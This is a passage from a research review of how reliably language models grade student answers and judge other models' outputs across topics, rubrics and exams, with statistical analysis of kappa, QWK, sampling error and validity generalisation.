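| Differences between essays on the same topic | 56.7% | 117 |
| Severity of the model | 16.7% | 64 |
| Model-by-essay | 14.3% | 59 |
| Repeat runs of the same model | 7.8% | 43 |
| Topic | 3.5% | 29 |
| Model-by-topic | 1.0% | 16 |

The bottom row, the grader-by-item interaction, is tiny. If one model was 60 points harsher than another on one topic, it was usually about 60 points harsher on the other seven. The models disagreed much more about individual essays. The model-by-essay part is about fourteen times as large as the model-by-topic part. It reflects how unusually high or low a model scores a particular essay, after allowing for the model's usual severity and random variation between runs.

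Model-by-topic variation in the Brazilian essays is about 1.6 percent of the score range. Model-by-set variation in the English essays, which is roughly comparable, is about 4.3 percent. Shifts shared by all the models also seem to be smaller in the Brazilian essays. Because this part of the analysis doesn't use human scores, any excess harshness that the models shared on one topic would appear in the topic row. That row is only 2.9 percent of the range, whereas the shared differences between the English sets are about 10 percent.

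This suggests that a model's severity carries over well to a new topic when the rubric, the scale and the kind of writing stay the same. The comparison can't show which of these matters, because they all change together from one English set to the next. A smaller test by Sunkavalli isolates the form of the rubric. Eleven models scored 125 of the Brazilian essays again, with a single overall mark instead of five separate ones. Their severity changed in different directions, by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores. Moving from the Brazilian essays to the English ones changed it by up to 0.84. So for some models, changing the form of the rubric mattered about as much as changing the language, the students and the task together.

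A grader's accuracy can still change between tasks that share a rubric, as Claude's results on the two biology items show. Two differences from the ENEM essays might explain this. The ENEM rubric has to work for any essay topic, while a biology criterion such as "the oxygen level in the cells changes" requires the grader to follow the facts of a particular question. The ENEM graders also used one prompt for all eight topics, whereas the two biology items had different prompts, which created many more opportunities for error.

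*Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and Zhai, 2025) shows the same contrast between changing the topic and changing the rubric. In the study, 187 science teachers watched three classroom videos. For each video, they wrote what they noticed about the students' ideas (the first task) and about how the teacher in the video responded to those ideas (the second task). Three people, GPT-4 and an older machine-learning system scored every answer as 0 or 1.

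On the first task, all five scorers were about equally severe on all three videos. On the second, the human scorers' severity varied noticeably from video to video, while GPT-4's and the older system's varied less. This suggests that machine scorers can be more consistent than people when the rubric stays the same and only the scenario changes.

GPT-4 became much more lenient when the task changed. Yang and colleagues measured leniency in logits, the logarithm of the odds that a scorer gives credit. GPT-4's leniency rose from 0.93 on the first task to 5.19 on the second, while all three human scorers became somewhat stricter. If the average human scorer is equally likely to give an answer a 0 or a 1, these figures imply that GPT-4 would give it a 1 about 76 percent of the time on the first task and more than 99 percent of the time on the second.

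This also makes consistency across the videos weaker evidence that GPT-4 handled new scenarios well. If it gave credit to nearly every answer on the second task, it had little opportunity to treat one video differently from another, so its consistency there may be due more to leniency. The older system's consistency is stronger evidence, since that system was the strictest of the five scorers.

### Models that grade other models' output

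*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024), an early broad survey, covered 20 evaluation tasks and found that language models' agreement with people varied widely from task to task. But the tasks in such a survey usually differ in both their texts and their human raters, so it can't easily show why agreement changes.

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, held more of this constant. Five models and three people rated the same 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life, in eight Indian languages. Only the rubric changed. "Task quality" asks whether an answer meets requirements that a rater can verify. The other two rubrics ask whether the language is acceptable and whether the answer contains made-up content. The table gives the average correlation between one rater and another:

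| Rubric | Model with human | Human with human | Model as share of human | Model with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | .418 | .474 | 88% | .530 |
| Made-up content | .239 | .364 | 66% | .349 |
| Acceptable language | .207 | .357 | 58% | .356 |

On task quality, the models agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other, but they fell well short of that on the other two rubrics. People also agreed less with each other on those two rubrics, but this explains only part of the drop, because model-human agreement fell much further. The rubric mattered more than the subject of the question. Across the three subjects, model-human agreement was 85 to 92 percent of human-human agreement on task quality, and 49 to 66 percent on the other rubrics.

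On the two weaker rubrics, the models agreed with each other about as much as the human raters did, but their judgements differed from the raters'. The change in accuracy was again mostly shared across the models, so a developer who checked one model's scores against another's would not have noticed it.

Mukherjee and colleagues think the important difference is whether a rubric has a verifiable answer. They had only one such rubric, so something else about it could be responsible. Their idea fits a result from *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), in which changing the data set made little difference to the grader. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked short answers as right or wrong by comparing them with a reference answer, and two people did the same for 400 of them. The model's chance-corrected agreement with the two people was .97 and .93, and the people's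 agreement with each other was .95. Agreement was at least .95 on the mathematics data sets. The two people agreed least on HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, at .85, but the model's agreement with one of them was still .97.

A model's agreement with human raters can also change when the task stays the same but the raters differ. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 summaries of news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers, who do small tasks online for pay, had already rated the summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The same model's scores correlated at .43 to .61 with the experts' average ratings, depending on the quality rated, but at only .03 to .07 with the crowdworkers'.

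Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about .62 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers were not rating at random. The model was not too weak to predict their ratings either, since the experts' ratings predicted them no better than the model's did. A model 64 times as large as the smallest one tested was also much better at predicting the experts' ratings, but no better at predicting the crowdworkers'. The two groups seem to have been rating different things. Their procedures also differed, because the experts did a second round in which they could see each other's first scores.

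If a model agrees well with people on one benchmark and poorly on another, the cause could be the people who supplied the reference scores. That explanation doesn't work for the biology study, where the same expert supplied the reference for both items, or for the three rubrics in the study by Mukherjee and colleagues.

A grader's consistency also varies between tasks. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three openly available models three times on each of several benchmarks, with the same prompts and settings. They measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when ratings are identical and about 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. One benchmark, SummaC, asks whether a summary is factually consistent with its article. Another, MT-Bench, asks which of two chatbot conversations is better, or whether they tie.

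| Model | SummaC | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | .788 | .563 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | .628 | .507 |
| Llama 3.1 | .326 | .265 |

All three models were less consistent on MT-Bench but ranked in the same order. Qwen 3, the most consistent, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3 percent of the MT-Bench comparisons. The two columns use slightly different versions of alpha, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. The order changed on a third benchmark, where Llama 3.1 was the most consistent of the three when rating the fluency of summaries, but not when rating their coherence, consistency or relevance.

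Which grader is most accurate also depends on the data set. SummaC combines six data sets, and Qwen 3 matched the human labels best overall. But DeepSeek-R1 did better on one of the six, and an older system did better on another, which had supplied some of its training examples. Qwen 3 would therefore have been a sensible choice for most of the data sets but the wrong one for at least two. A test of a grader's consistency also has to be repeated on each new task, because a good result on SummaC would have been misleading about MT-Bench.

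### Do newer models vary less?

Most of this evidence comes from older models. Hardy's data cover models from BERT, a Google model from 2018, to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4. Haldar and Hockenmaier tested only open models. Mukherjee and colleagues used five models in their three-rubric comparison, including GPT-4 and Grok 4. Sunkavalli's more recent panel went up to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Better models might make fewer errors on every task, which would leave less room for differences between tasks.

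Several studies from the summer of 2026 used newer models but don't establish how often a grader's accuracy changes between tasks. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) covers GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its summary figures are averages over seven questions, which could hide a large error on one of them. In *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), Claude Opus 5 regraded 20 laboratory tasks. It matched the original grading model's score exactly 81.2 percent of the time and was slightly more lenient, but there were no human scores to show which model was right.

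Two others do break down their results. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) sorts questions into four levels of cognitive difficulty, and agreement with human markers changed only moderately between them. For one version of the Claude grader, it stayed between about .77 and .84. In *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026), several models filled in a checklist about the quality of published research. Their average rate of agreement with a human ranged from about 10 percent on one question to nearly 100 percent on others. The models also differed from each other most on the questions with low agreement. Part of this is unavoidable, because models that all agree with the human nearly every time can't differ much. Still, the choice of model tends to matter most on the questions where models do worst.

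The most useful test of recent models comes from Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*. They graded two university exams, one in computer vision with 570 students and one in machine learning with 1,038. Two people had marked each student's work. The two markers' totals differed by an average of 2.61 points out of 35 on the vision exam and 5.13 out of about 65 on the machine-learning exam. The table divides each model's mean absolute error by that human difference, so a figure below 1 means that the model was closer to the human average than the two people were to each other:

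| Model | Vision exam | Machine-learning exam |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 1.28 | 1.47 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.36 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.80 | 0.84 |

This comparison favours the models a little, because the average of two people's scores varies less than one person's scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 came first and second on both exams, but the order below them changed. Flash-Lite, the cheapest of Google's models in the study, came third on one exam and last on the other. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 fell short of the human level on the vision exam but met it on the other.

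The 17 open models in the study were much less predictable. The rank correlation between their errors on the two exams was −.07, so knowing which model did best on one exam didn't help in choosing one for the other. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B was the least accurate of the 17 on the vision exam and statistically tied for best on the machine-learning exam. A model could also be too harsh on one exam and too generous on the other. For the students that Habibullah and colleagues set aside for testing, Llama-3.1-8B gave an average of 19.8 points on the vision exam, where the human markers gave 25.3, and 40.5 on the machine-learning exam, where they gave 30.9. Part of this change was shared across models, since 15 of the 17 marked the machine-learning exam too generously.

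Each of these figures covers a whole exam of three main questions, so the swings on single questions may be larger. They also come from one university, and none of the studies here tested the models released in the autumn of 2026. But the figures show that order reversals like Claude's still happen with models from 2026, and that the strongest models were less prone to them than the weaker ones, at least on these two exams.

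## Can chance or the choice of measure explain the difference?

Explanations such as chance or the choice of measure don't account for the difference in how well Claude graded the two biology items, though they do account for part of the variation in other studies. A short calculation is usually enough to show whether they apply.

### Graders often change places by luck

With three graders, chance can easily put the same grader first on one item and last on another. Suppose the three are equally good and their order on each item is random. The best grader on the first item then has a one-in-three chance of coming last on the second, and the worst has a one-in-three chance of coming first. Both happen together one time in six. So in half of all such studies (1/3 + 1/3 − 1/6), some grader would be best on one item and worst on the other.

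A complete reversal is rarer with more graders, but large shifts in rank still occur when the scores are close together. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 models as graders on several benchmarks. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on the chatbot comparisons of MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, whose labels depend on objective correctness. But the 21 kappas on MT-Bench ranged only from .376 to .511, so neighbours in the ranking were less than .007 apart on average. A kappa of .45 from 2,391 comparisons has a standard error of about .015 if chance agreement is about a third, so the order in the middle of that ranking is weak evidence of which models grade better.

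The kappas themselves are more informative. On MT-Bench, Llama's kappa was .008 higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.4's, a lead that could easily be luck. On JudgeBench it was .323 lower, a gap too large to be luck even with only 350 items.

Sunkavalli's essay study included a formal test for reversals, planned before any data came in, to check whether differences in severity distort a ranking of models by QWK. Sunkavalli used a random half of the Brazilian essays to estimate how severe each of the twelve models was on each competency, then subtracted those estimates from the scores on the other half, rounded to the nearest permitted score, and ranked the models with and without the correction.

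Sixteen of the 66 pairs of models changed places, but the largest reversal was only .029 in QWK. To see how large a reversal chance could produce, Sunkavalli shuffled the severity corrections among the models many times and noted the largest reversal each time. It was below .107 in 95 percent of the shuffles, so chance could easily produce a reversal of .029.

This test could only have detected reversals of more than about .11, which is large given that the twelve models' QWKs range from .18 to .38. The result therefore doesn't show that severity has no effect on rankings. The top five models on the tested half were within .031 of each other, so the test would probably have missed any reordering among them. It also compared two rankings on the same essays, so it can't show whether a ranking on one item holds on another.

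In the biology study, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 were only 0.04 errors apart on the anaemia item, so their order is meaningless. Claude was more than 2.4 errors behind both, a gap that needs explaining regardless of how the models rank.

### How much could the choice of students matter?

Gurin Schleifer and colleagues tested every grader on 152 answers to each item, and another 152 students would have produced slightly different averages. The standard error measures the typical size of such variation. It equals the standard deviation of the errors divided by the square root of the number of answers. Claude's standard deviation was 0.82 on smoking and 1.99 on anaemia, which gives:

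- Smoking: 0.82 / √152 = 0.067
- Anaemia: 1.99 / √152 = 0.161
- Difference between them: √(0.067² + 0.161²) = 0.17

The difference is 3.86 − 0.91 = 2.95 errors, or 17 standard errors. Statisticians usually start to doubt that chance explains a difference at about two standard errors.

This calculation treats the two sets of answers as independent, although the same students wrote both. In the worst case, Claude would have graded the anaemia answers badly for the same students whose smoking answers it graded well. The standard error would then be 0.067 + 0.161, or 0.23, and the gap would still be 13 times as large. The published averages also give rare scores as much weight as common ones, which raises the standard error under independence from 0.17 to about 0.19. Random variation in Claude's output needs no separate allowance because it already contributes to the spread of errors across answers.

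The same arithmetic shows which of the study's other differences to take seriously:

| Comparison | Difference in errors | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: anaemia minus smoking | 2.95 | 0.17 | 17 |
| Anaemia: Claude minus GPT-4o | 2.48 | 0.18 | 14 |
| Smoking: GPT-4o minus Claude | 0.49 | 0.09 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2: smoking minus anaemia | 0.24 | 0.11 | 2 |
| Smoking: Claude minus fine-tuned model | 0.12 | 0.10 | 1 |
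| Anaemia: GPT-5.2 minus GPT-4o | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.4 |

Claude's lead over GPT-4o on smoking is real too, so both halves of the reversal hold up. Claude did slightly worse than the fine-tuned model on smoking, but that difference could be chance.

The standard error of 0.17 covers only the variation expected from grading new students with the same prompts. The researchers drew the exemplars for each prompt at random, and only once. Another draw might have changed Claude's results by much more, but the size of that effect can't be estimated from a single draw per prompt.

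Two items are also too few to show how much Claude's accuracy usually varies between items. The errors on the two items, 0.91 and 3.86, have a standard deviation of 2.1. If errors across items follow a normal distribution, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.9 to 67, on a scale where the largest possible error is 10. So the study shows that this set-up graded these two items with very different accuracy, but not how unusual that difference is.

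### Kappa can fall when the grader hasn't changed

The biology study counted errors, but most grading studies report some form of kappa, which also depends on the mix of scores. For example, a grader might mark 100 responses to each of two yes/no items. On both items, it scores 90 responses correctly, passes five wrong answers and fails five right ones.

On the first item, half of the responses are right. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. On the second item, 90 of the 100 responses are right. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. QWK gives the same two values, because it equals plain kappa when there are only two possible scores. By the usual conventions, the grader is strong on the first item and unacceptable on the second, although its accuracy is 90 percent on both.

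This drop reflects a real problem with the grading. The grader passed five of the second item's ten wrong answers, so a teacher using it to find students who needed help would miss half of them. The mix of right and wrong answers can also lower kappa by itself. If the grader misjudged 10 percent of right answers and 10 percent of wrong answers on both items, kappa would still be .80 on the first item but .59 on the second.

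In extreme cases, kappa can be negative even when two raters usually agree. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which is about extracting the reasoning from court judgments, reports a QWK of −.11 for ratings of the form of summaries, although the two sets of ratings were identical 78.6 percent of the time and never more than one point apart. An invented example with 14 summaries reproduces these figures. Both raters give 11 summaries the top mark. Each of the other three gets the top mark from one rater and one point less from the other, with the first rater giving the lower mark once and the second giving it twice. The raters agree on 11 of 14 summaries, or 78.6 percent. But because both give the top mark nearly every time, chance agreement is 80.6 percent, and kappa is (0.786 − 0.806) / (1 − 0.806) = −.11. QWK was .85 for another measure in the same study, whose values were well spread.

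Some researchers avoid kappa for this reason. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) deliberately used lopsided samples to check its human labels, and reports raw agreement and two alternatives instead. One is PABAK, a version of kappa that assumes chance agreement of one half when there are two scores, which makes it equal to 2 × agreement − 1. The other is Gwet's AC1, which sets chance agreement at 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of "right" scores given by the two raters. The table applies all the measures to the invented items above, and adds a "grader" that passes everybody:

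| Item and grader | Wrong answers passed | Right answers failed | Raw agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 right answers out of 100 | 5 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 90% | .80 | .80 | .80 |
| 90 right, errors split evenly | 5 of 10 | 5 of 90 | 90% | .44 | .80 | .88 |
| 90 right, equal error rates | 1 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 90% | .59 | .80 | .87 |
| 90 right, everybody passes | 10 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 90% | .00 | .80 | .89 |

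The alternatives have a worse problem than kappa does. Only kappa is zero for the grader that ignores the answers. AC1 is highest for that grader, and PABAK is the same for all four graders. It is safest to publish the two columns of error counts, so readers can calculate any of the measures.

Comparisons also go wrong when two measures cover different responses. Norman and colleagues attribute a gap of 34 to 41 percentage points between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench to correcting for chance, but their raw agreement also leaves out the comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa includes them. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, raw agreement was 84.9 percent and kappa was .511. If chance agreement is one third, that kappa means the model matched people on about 67 percent of all comparisons. Roughly half of the model's gap therefore comes from including the ties, and the rest from correcting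 for chance.

Correction for chance doesn't affect Claude's results on the biology items, because they are counts of the criteria scored differently. But a grader's QWK can differ greatly between two items with different mixes of scores, even if the grader treats right and wrong answers the same way on both.

### The same grader in two different classes

A plain average of errors also depends on the mix of scores if the grader makes more errors on some answers than on others. Most of the graders in the biology study made the most errors on partly correct answers. On the smoking item, GPT-5.2 averaged 1.10 errors on answers that met none of the ten criteria and 0.09 on answers that met them all, so it would make about 0.6 errors per answer in a class split evenly between those two scores. It averaged 2.25, 2.70 and 2.96 errors on answers that met four, five and six criteria, so it would make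 about 2.6 per answer in a class spread evenly over those scores. That is more than four times as many errors from the same model and prompt on the same question.

The mix can even decide which of two graders looks better. The table uses the published error rates for the anaemia item:

| Class | GPT-5.2 | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over scores 4 to 6 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Split evenly between scores 9 and 10 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

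A school that tested the two graders on its best students would rightly choose GPT-5.2 for those students, while a school that tested them on middling students would rightly choose the fine-tuned model for theirs. If the first school repeated the test with a weaker class, it might conclude that GPT-5.2 had become erratic.

This can't have happened to Claude. The overall averages weight every score equally, so the mix of scores can't affect them. The individual rates rule it out even more clearly, because Claude's highest average error at any score on smoking (1.61, at a score of 6) was below its lowest on anaemia (1.76, at a score of 9). Claude would therefore have had a higher average error on anaemia with any mix of scores.

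Few studies publish error rates for each score. When a study does, readers can compare two items fairly by weighting both items' error rates by the same mix of scores, just as demographers compare death rates in a young country and an old one by applying the same mix of ages to both.

### A different set of human markers

A grader's accuracy also depends on whose scores count as correct. In Narayanan's study of news summaries, the same model agreed fairly well with the experts but hardly at all with the crowdworkers.

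The usual check on human ratings would not have caught this. Researchers often allow for noise in the reference by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the reference's reliability:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √reliability

For ratings of coherence, Narayanan estimated the reliability of the experts' average at .79 and that of the crowdworkers' average at .83. Correcting for unreliability in these averages raises the model's correlation with the experts from .57 to .64 and leaves its correlation with the crowdworkers at .03. Both panels are sound by this standard, but the members of a panel can agree with each other without rating what the researcher intended them to rate.

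Narayanan also measured how much of the variation in the ratings was explained by the system that wrote each summary and how much by the article it summarised. Sixteen computer systems had each summarised the same 100 articles. The system explained 18 to 34 percent of the variation in the experts' ratings, but only about 1 percent in the crowdworkers', no more than random shuffling would produce. The article explained 11 to 16 percent of the variation in the crowdworkers' ratings. The crowdworkers may have been reacting partly to the news stories themselves, but Narayanan doesn't identify the cause.

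Two simpler explanations failed. If the crowdworkers had just rated each summary on one general impression, their overall ratings should have followed the experts' overall ratings, but the correlation was .07. They weren't rewarding length either, since its correlation with their ratings was at most .09. The evidence comes from one data set and one family of models, partly because few data sets include ratings of the same texts by two separate panels.

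The experts' existing scores show that Claude would still have done worse on anaemia than on smoking if it had been compared with the second expert instead of the first. If Claude differs from the first expert on four criteria, and the second expert differs from the first on one, then Claude must differ from the second on three to five. The same limits apply to averages. The two experts differed on an average of 0.29 criteria on anaemia, so Claude would make at least 3.86 − 0.29 = 3.57 errors against the second expert. On smoking, where the experts differed by 0.20, it would make at most 0.91 + 0.20 = 1.11. The gap would still be at least 2.46 errors.

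The two experts had discussed the rubric with each other, so a more independent marker might differ more from them. But to match Claude's scores, that marker would have to give credit to answers the experts thought had nothing right, withhold credit from answers they thought complete, and do both far more on the anaemia question than on the smoking question.

### Subtracting chance from the spread between items

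These checks work for a single pair of items. With results on many items, it is better to estimate how much of the spread between them chance alone would produce. Industrial psychologists developed a method for this in the 1970s, when they faced the same problem with hiring tests.

From about 1925, as DeGeest and Schmidt (2011), in *The impact of research synthesis methods on industrial–organizational psychology*, recount, the prevailing view was that a test's power to predict job performance depended on subtle features of each workplace. A test might correlate well with performance in one office and hardly at all in another that seemed identical. Employers therefore had to pay for a new validation study in each place. In 1977 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter proposed that most of these differences might not be real. Their approach, known as *validity generalisation*, starts with the variance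 that chance alone would produce in a correlation:

sampling variance = (1 − ρ²)² / (N − 1)

Here N is the number of people in a study and ρ is the true correlation. Nobody knows the true value, so the analyst uses the average across all the studies. The next step is a subtraction:

remaining variance = observed variance − average sampling variance

The square root of the remainder estimates how much the results would still vary if every study had an unlimited number of people.

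In an example from DeGeest and Schmidt, 16 studies of one clerical test found correlations with job performance from .02 to .39, with a mean of .20 and a standard deviation of .08. Only half were statistically significant. The smallest study had 30 people, for which the formula gives a standard deviation of (1 − 0.20²) / √29 = .18, so a true correlation of .20 could easily have come out at .02 or .38. Sampling error accounted for 98 percent of the variance across the 16 studies, so the workplaces hardly differed in how well the test predicted performance.

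Schmidt, Law and colleagues (1993), in *Refinements in Validity Generalization Methods*, describe a check that doesn't rely on the formula. If workplaces caused the differences, repeated studies in the same workplace should agree. In two earlier analyses, studies from the same workplace varied about as much as studies from different workplaces. The equivalent for a grader is to divide the responses to one item into random batches and calculate the agreement in each. If agreement varies as much between batches as between items, there is no evidence that the items differ.

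The same subtraction works for graders. In *Interpretability from the Ground Up*, GPT-4.1 with exemplars had QWKs of .34 to .76 on the ten ASAP-SAS questions, with a mean of .63 and a standard deviation of about .12. QWK behaves enough like a correlation for a rough calculation. The outcome depends heavily on how many responses there are to each item:

| Responses per item | Standard deviation from chance | Share of observed variance | Standard deviation left over |
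|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | .11 | 87% | .04 |
| 100 | .06 | 25% | .10 |
| 500 | .03 | 5% | .12 |

With 30 responses per question, QWKs from .34 to .76 would give little reason to think that GPT-4.1 graded some questions better than others. With 500 responses per question, nearly all of that spread would reflect real differences in how well it graded them.

The formula is less accurate for high values, because the sampling variance of a correlation shrinks as the correlation approaches 1. Hardy therefore converted each QWK before analysing it:

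z = ½ ln((1 + QWK) / (1 − QWK))

On this scale, the standard error of a correlation is about 1 / √(N − 3), whatever the size of the correlation. The QWKs of .34 and .76 become 0.35 and 1.00, which are 0.64 apart. These are the lowest and highest of ten results, and the extremes of ten random draws from a normal distribution are typically about 3.1 standard deviations apart. With 30 responses per item, chance alone would put the best and worst items about 0.59 apart, almost the distance observed. With 500, it would put them 0.14 apart. For a published result, drawing repeated random samples from the actual responses and recalculating QWK each time is safer, because neither formula allows for an unusual mix of scores.

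The percentage in the third column is easy to misread because it depends on sample size. McDaniel, Hirsh and Schmidt criticised a rival analysis of hiring tests for concluding that much of the variation was real because chance explained only a small percentage of it. The studies in that analysis were larger, so they had less sampling error, and a small percentage was to be expected. The amount of variation that chance doesn't explain matters more than the percentage. If grading accuracy varied by .02 in QWK between items, the difference would hardly matter, even if a huge sample showed that chance explained none of it.

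The subtraction becomes unreliable when there are few results. Schmidt and colleagues analysed 32 sets of studies of clerical workers. In one set of only seven correlations, the variance expected from chance and other artefacts was 377 percent of the variance observed, because those seven studies happened to agree unusually well. In another set the figure was 23 percent. After the researchers improved their formulas, the average across all the sets was 82 percent. They attributed the remaining 18 percent mostly to artefacts they could not correct for, and concluded that the true variation was close to zero. That conclusion is a judgement, since the subtraction can't show whether the remainder is artefact or real.

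The three few-shot graders in the biology study have only two results each, so the same caution applies with even more force. Still, the contrast between them is stark:

| Grader | Errors on smoking and anaemia | Observed variance | Variance expected from chance | Standard deviation left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.91 and 3.86 | 4.35 | 0.015 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.66 and 1.42 | 0.029 | 0.006 | 0.15 |
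| GPT-4o | 1.40 and 1.38 | 0.0002 | 0.005 | 0 |

The difference between GPT-4o's two results is smaller than would normally be expected by chance, so it needs no other explanation. For Claude, sampling accounts for less than 0.5% of the variance.

Subtracting GPT-4o's change between the two items from Claude's leaves a remainder of 2.97 errors, with a standard error of about 0.20, which a difference in the items' general difficulty does not explain. But besides a grader-by-item interaction, the remainder may contain the effects of an unlucky draw of exemplars or of mistakes in the data, like the mismatched scores that Hardy found. Schmidt and colleagues counted computational and typing errors among the artefacts that no formula removes, and quoted a veteran of the field who had found errors in every data set he had run.

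## What about a question makes it hard for a model to grade?

Models tend to grade badly when a question has no definite answer, when its rubric omits the conditions for credit, or when the rubric gives no credit for something true. Researchers have tested some of these causes by changing a rubric or a reference solution and having the same model regrade the same responses. They have inferred others by comparing questions that differ in several ways, which is weaker evidence.

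A feature of the question can't by itself explain why Claude failed on the anaemia item, because both GPT models graded it much better. But such a feature can allow errors that only some graders make.

### Definite answers and open ones

Yeadon and colleagues compared structured questions, essays and plots in physics, mostly from one degree programme at Durham University. The markers were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1, although the last two did not accept images and so did not mark the plots. The table gives the lowest and highest rank correlation with human marks among the models:

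| Work | Amount | Spearman's ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Durham exam questions, no solution supplied | 771 | .61 to .69 |
| School and textbook questions, no solution supplied | 1,151 | .72 to .85 |
| Essays, no marking guidance | 55 scripts of five essays | −.01 to .15 |
| Plots made with code | 1,400 | .84 to .91 |

Claude's correlation was .69 on the exam questions, .15 on the essays and .91 on the plots, so its results in one format were a poor guide to the others.

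Yeadon and colleagues think the formats differ in how clearly they define a correct response. A calculation has a right answer, and a good plot has labelled axes, units and a sensible scale, but an essay marker has to weigh content, argument and style against each other. This explanation is plausible but remains an inference, because the formats also differed in who did the work, who marked it and what the markers could see. For the plots, the models saw each image and the notebook leading up to it, while the human markers saw only the submitted PDF.

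GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, not students, wrote the structured answers. AI-written answers may contain different errors from students' answers and may be closer to what the grading models would write, which could inflate agreement. Yeadon and colleagues therefore treat their results on these questions as an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a real exam.

The human essay marks are a bigger problem because the markers barely agreed. Five people marked every script, and the average rank correlation between pairs of markers was .054. Two marks for the same script differed by 6.84 points on average, about as much as if each person had drawn marks at random from the same distribution. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of the five marks has a reliability of about .22, so even a perfect grader would have a correlation of only about .47 with it. The true limit on that correlation could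 be zero, because the confidence interval for the markers' agreement includes zero.

The essay result therefore doesn't show that models can't judge essays. *AutoSCORE* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B reached a rank correlation of .55 on a set of school essays. The essay result is also consistent with Hardy's finding that human agreement did not predict model agreement on ten short-answer questions. A model has no consistent human grade to match when people don't agree at all, but it may still fail when they do.

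*Automated Scoring of Short Answer Questions with Large Language Models* (Frohn, Burleigh and Chen, 2025) reports a similar pattern in school algebra and English. Several models graded many questions almost perfectly but did worse on others. According to Khan Academy's repository of the same name, which contains the data for 20 questions, models did best when the answers were short and narrow in scope.

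Each question had 20 correct and 20 incorrect responses, so differences in the mix of scores can't explain this pattern. But with 40 responses per question, a grader that is right 90 percent of the time has a standard error of about 5 percentage points on each. The study also compared existing questions rather than narrowing or broadening the same one, so the role of length and scope is again an inference.

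The gap in grading error between question types can be fairly small. In *Large-scale AI grading of handwritten physics assessments* (Pathak, Tiwary and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 graded 520 exam submissions using detailed rubrics. In the second round of grading, the average error was 6.6 percent of the available marks for experimental data and graphs, 7.6 percent for calculations, 7.7 percent for diagrams, and 10.7 percent for written explanations.

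### What a correct or false solution changes

Yeadon and colleagues ran an experiment on the school and textbook questions. The models marked every answer once with no solution, once with the official solution and once with a false one. DeepSeek-V3.2 made the false solutions by altering correct ones, for instance by flipping a sign, doubling the main number or making it ten times too large. The table shows the average error as a share of the available marks:

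| Model | No solution | Correct solution | False solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | .092 | .070 | .216 |
| Grok 4.1 | .112 | .101 | .384 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | .120 | .065 | .249 |
| GPT-5.2 | .131 | .083 | .381 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | .185 | .112 | .369 |

Including a correct solution in the prompt reduced every model's error, while including a false one raised it to at least about twice what it was with no solution. Every prompt with a solution also included instructions to compare the answer with that solution and to mark strictly, which partly explains why some models rejected correct answers.

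However, the models did not follow the false solutions completely. On the 652 answers that people had given full marks, they withheld between 29 and 60 percent of the marks, depending on the model. Their rank correlations with human marks stayed between .59 and .74. If the models had rejected every answer that differed from the false solution, correct answers would have scored no better than wrong ones. In some cases the alteration may not have affected the part of the solution that mattered, and in others the models probably used their own knowledge of physics.

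When grading without the official solution, all five models gave full marks to 13 answers that human graders had given zero. One of the questions asked for the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool. The answer gave about 4.2 million newtons, which is the weight of the water. The official solution gives 28 million newtons because it includes the air pressing down on the water.

Supplying the official solutions cut these cases from 13 to 2, since the models then had a number to compare with. It did not help with the opposite error, where people gave an answer full marks and all five models gave it none. Those cases went from 9 to 12, which is too small a change to mean much. In one of them, the official solution was 9.4 yards and the models rejected 9.361, the same answer before rounding. A sample solution doesn't define how far an answer may differ from it in value or wording.

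### Exemplars moved the marks but not the order

For the essays, the models marked in three ways: with no guidance, with the course's marking guidance, and with that guidance plus five scored scripts. The scored scripts ranged from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the human marks. In the table, the last two columns use the average mark of the five models:

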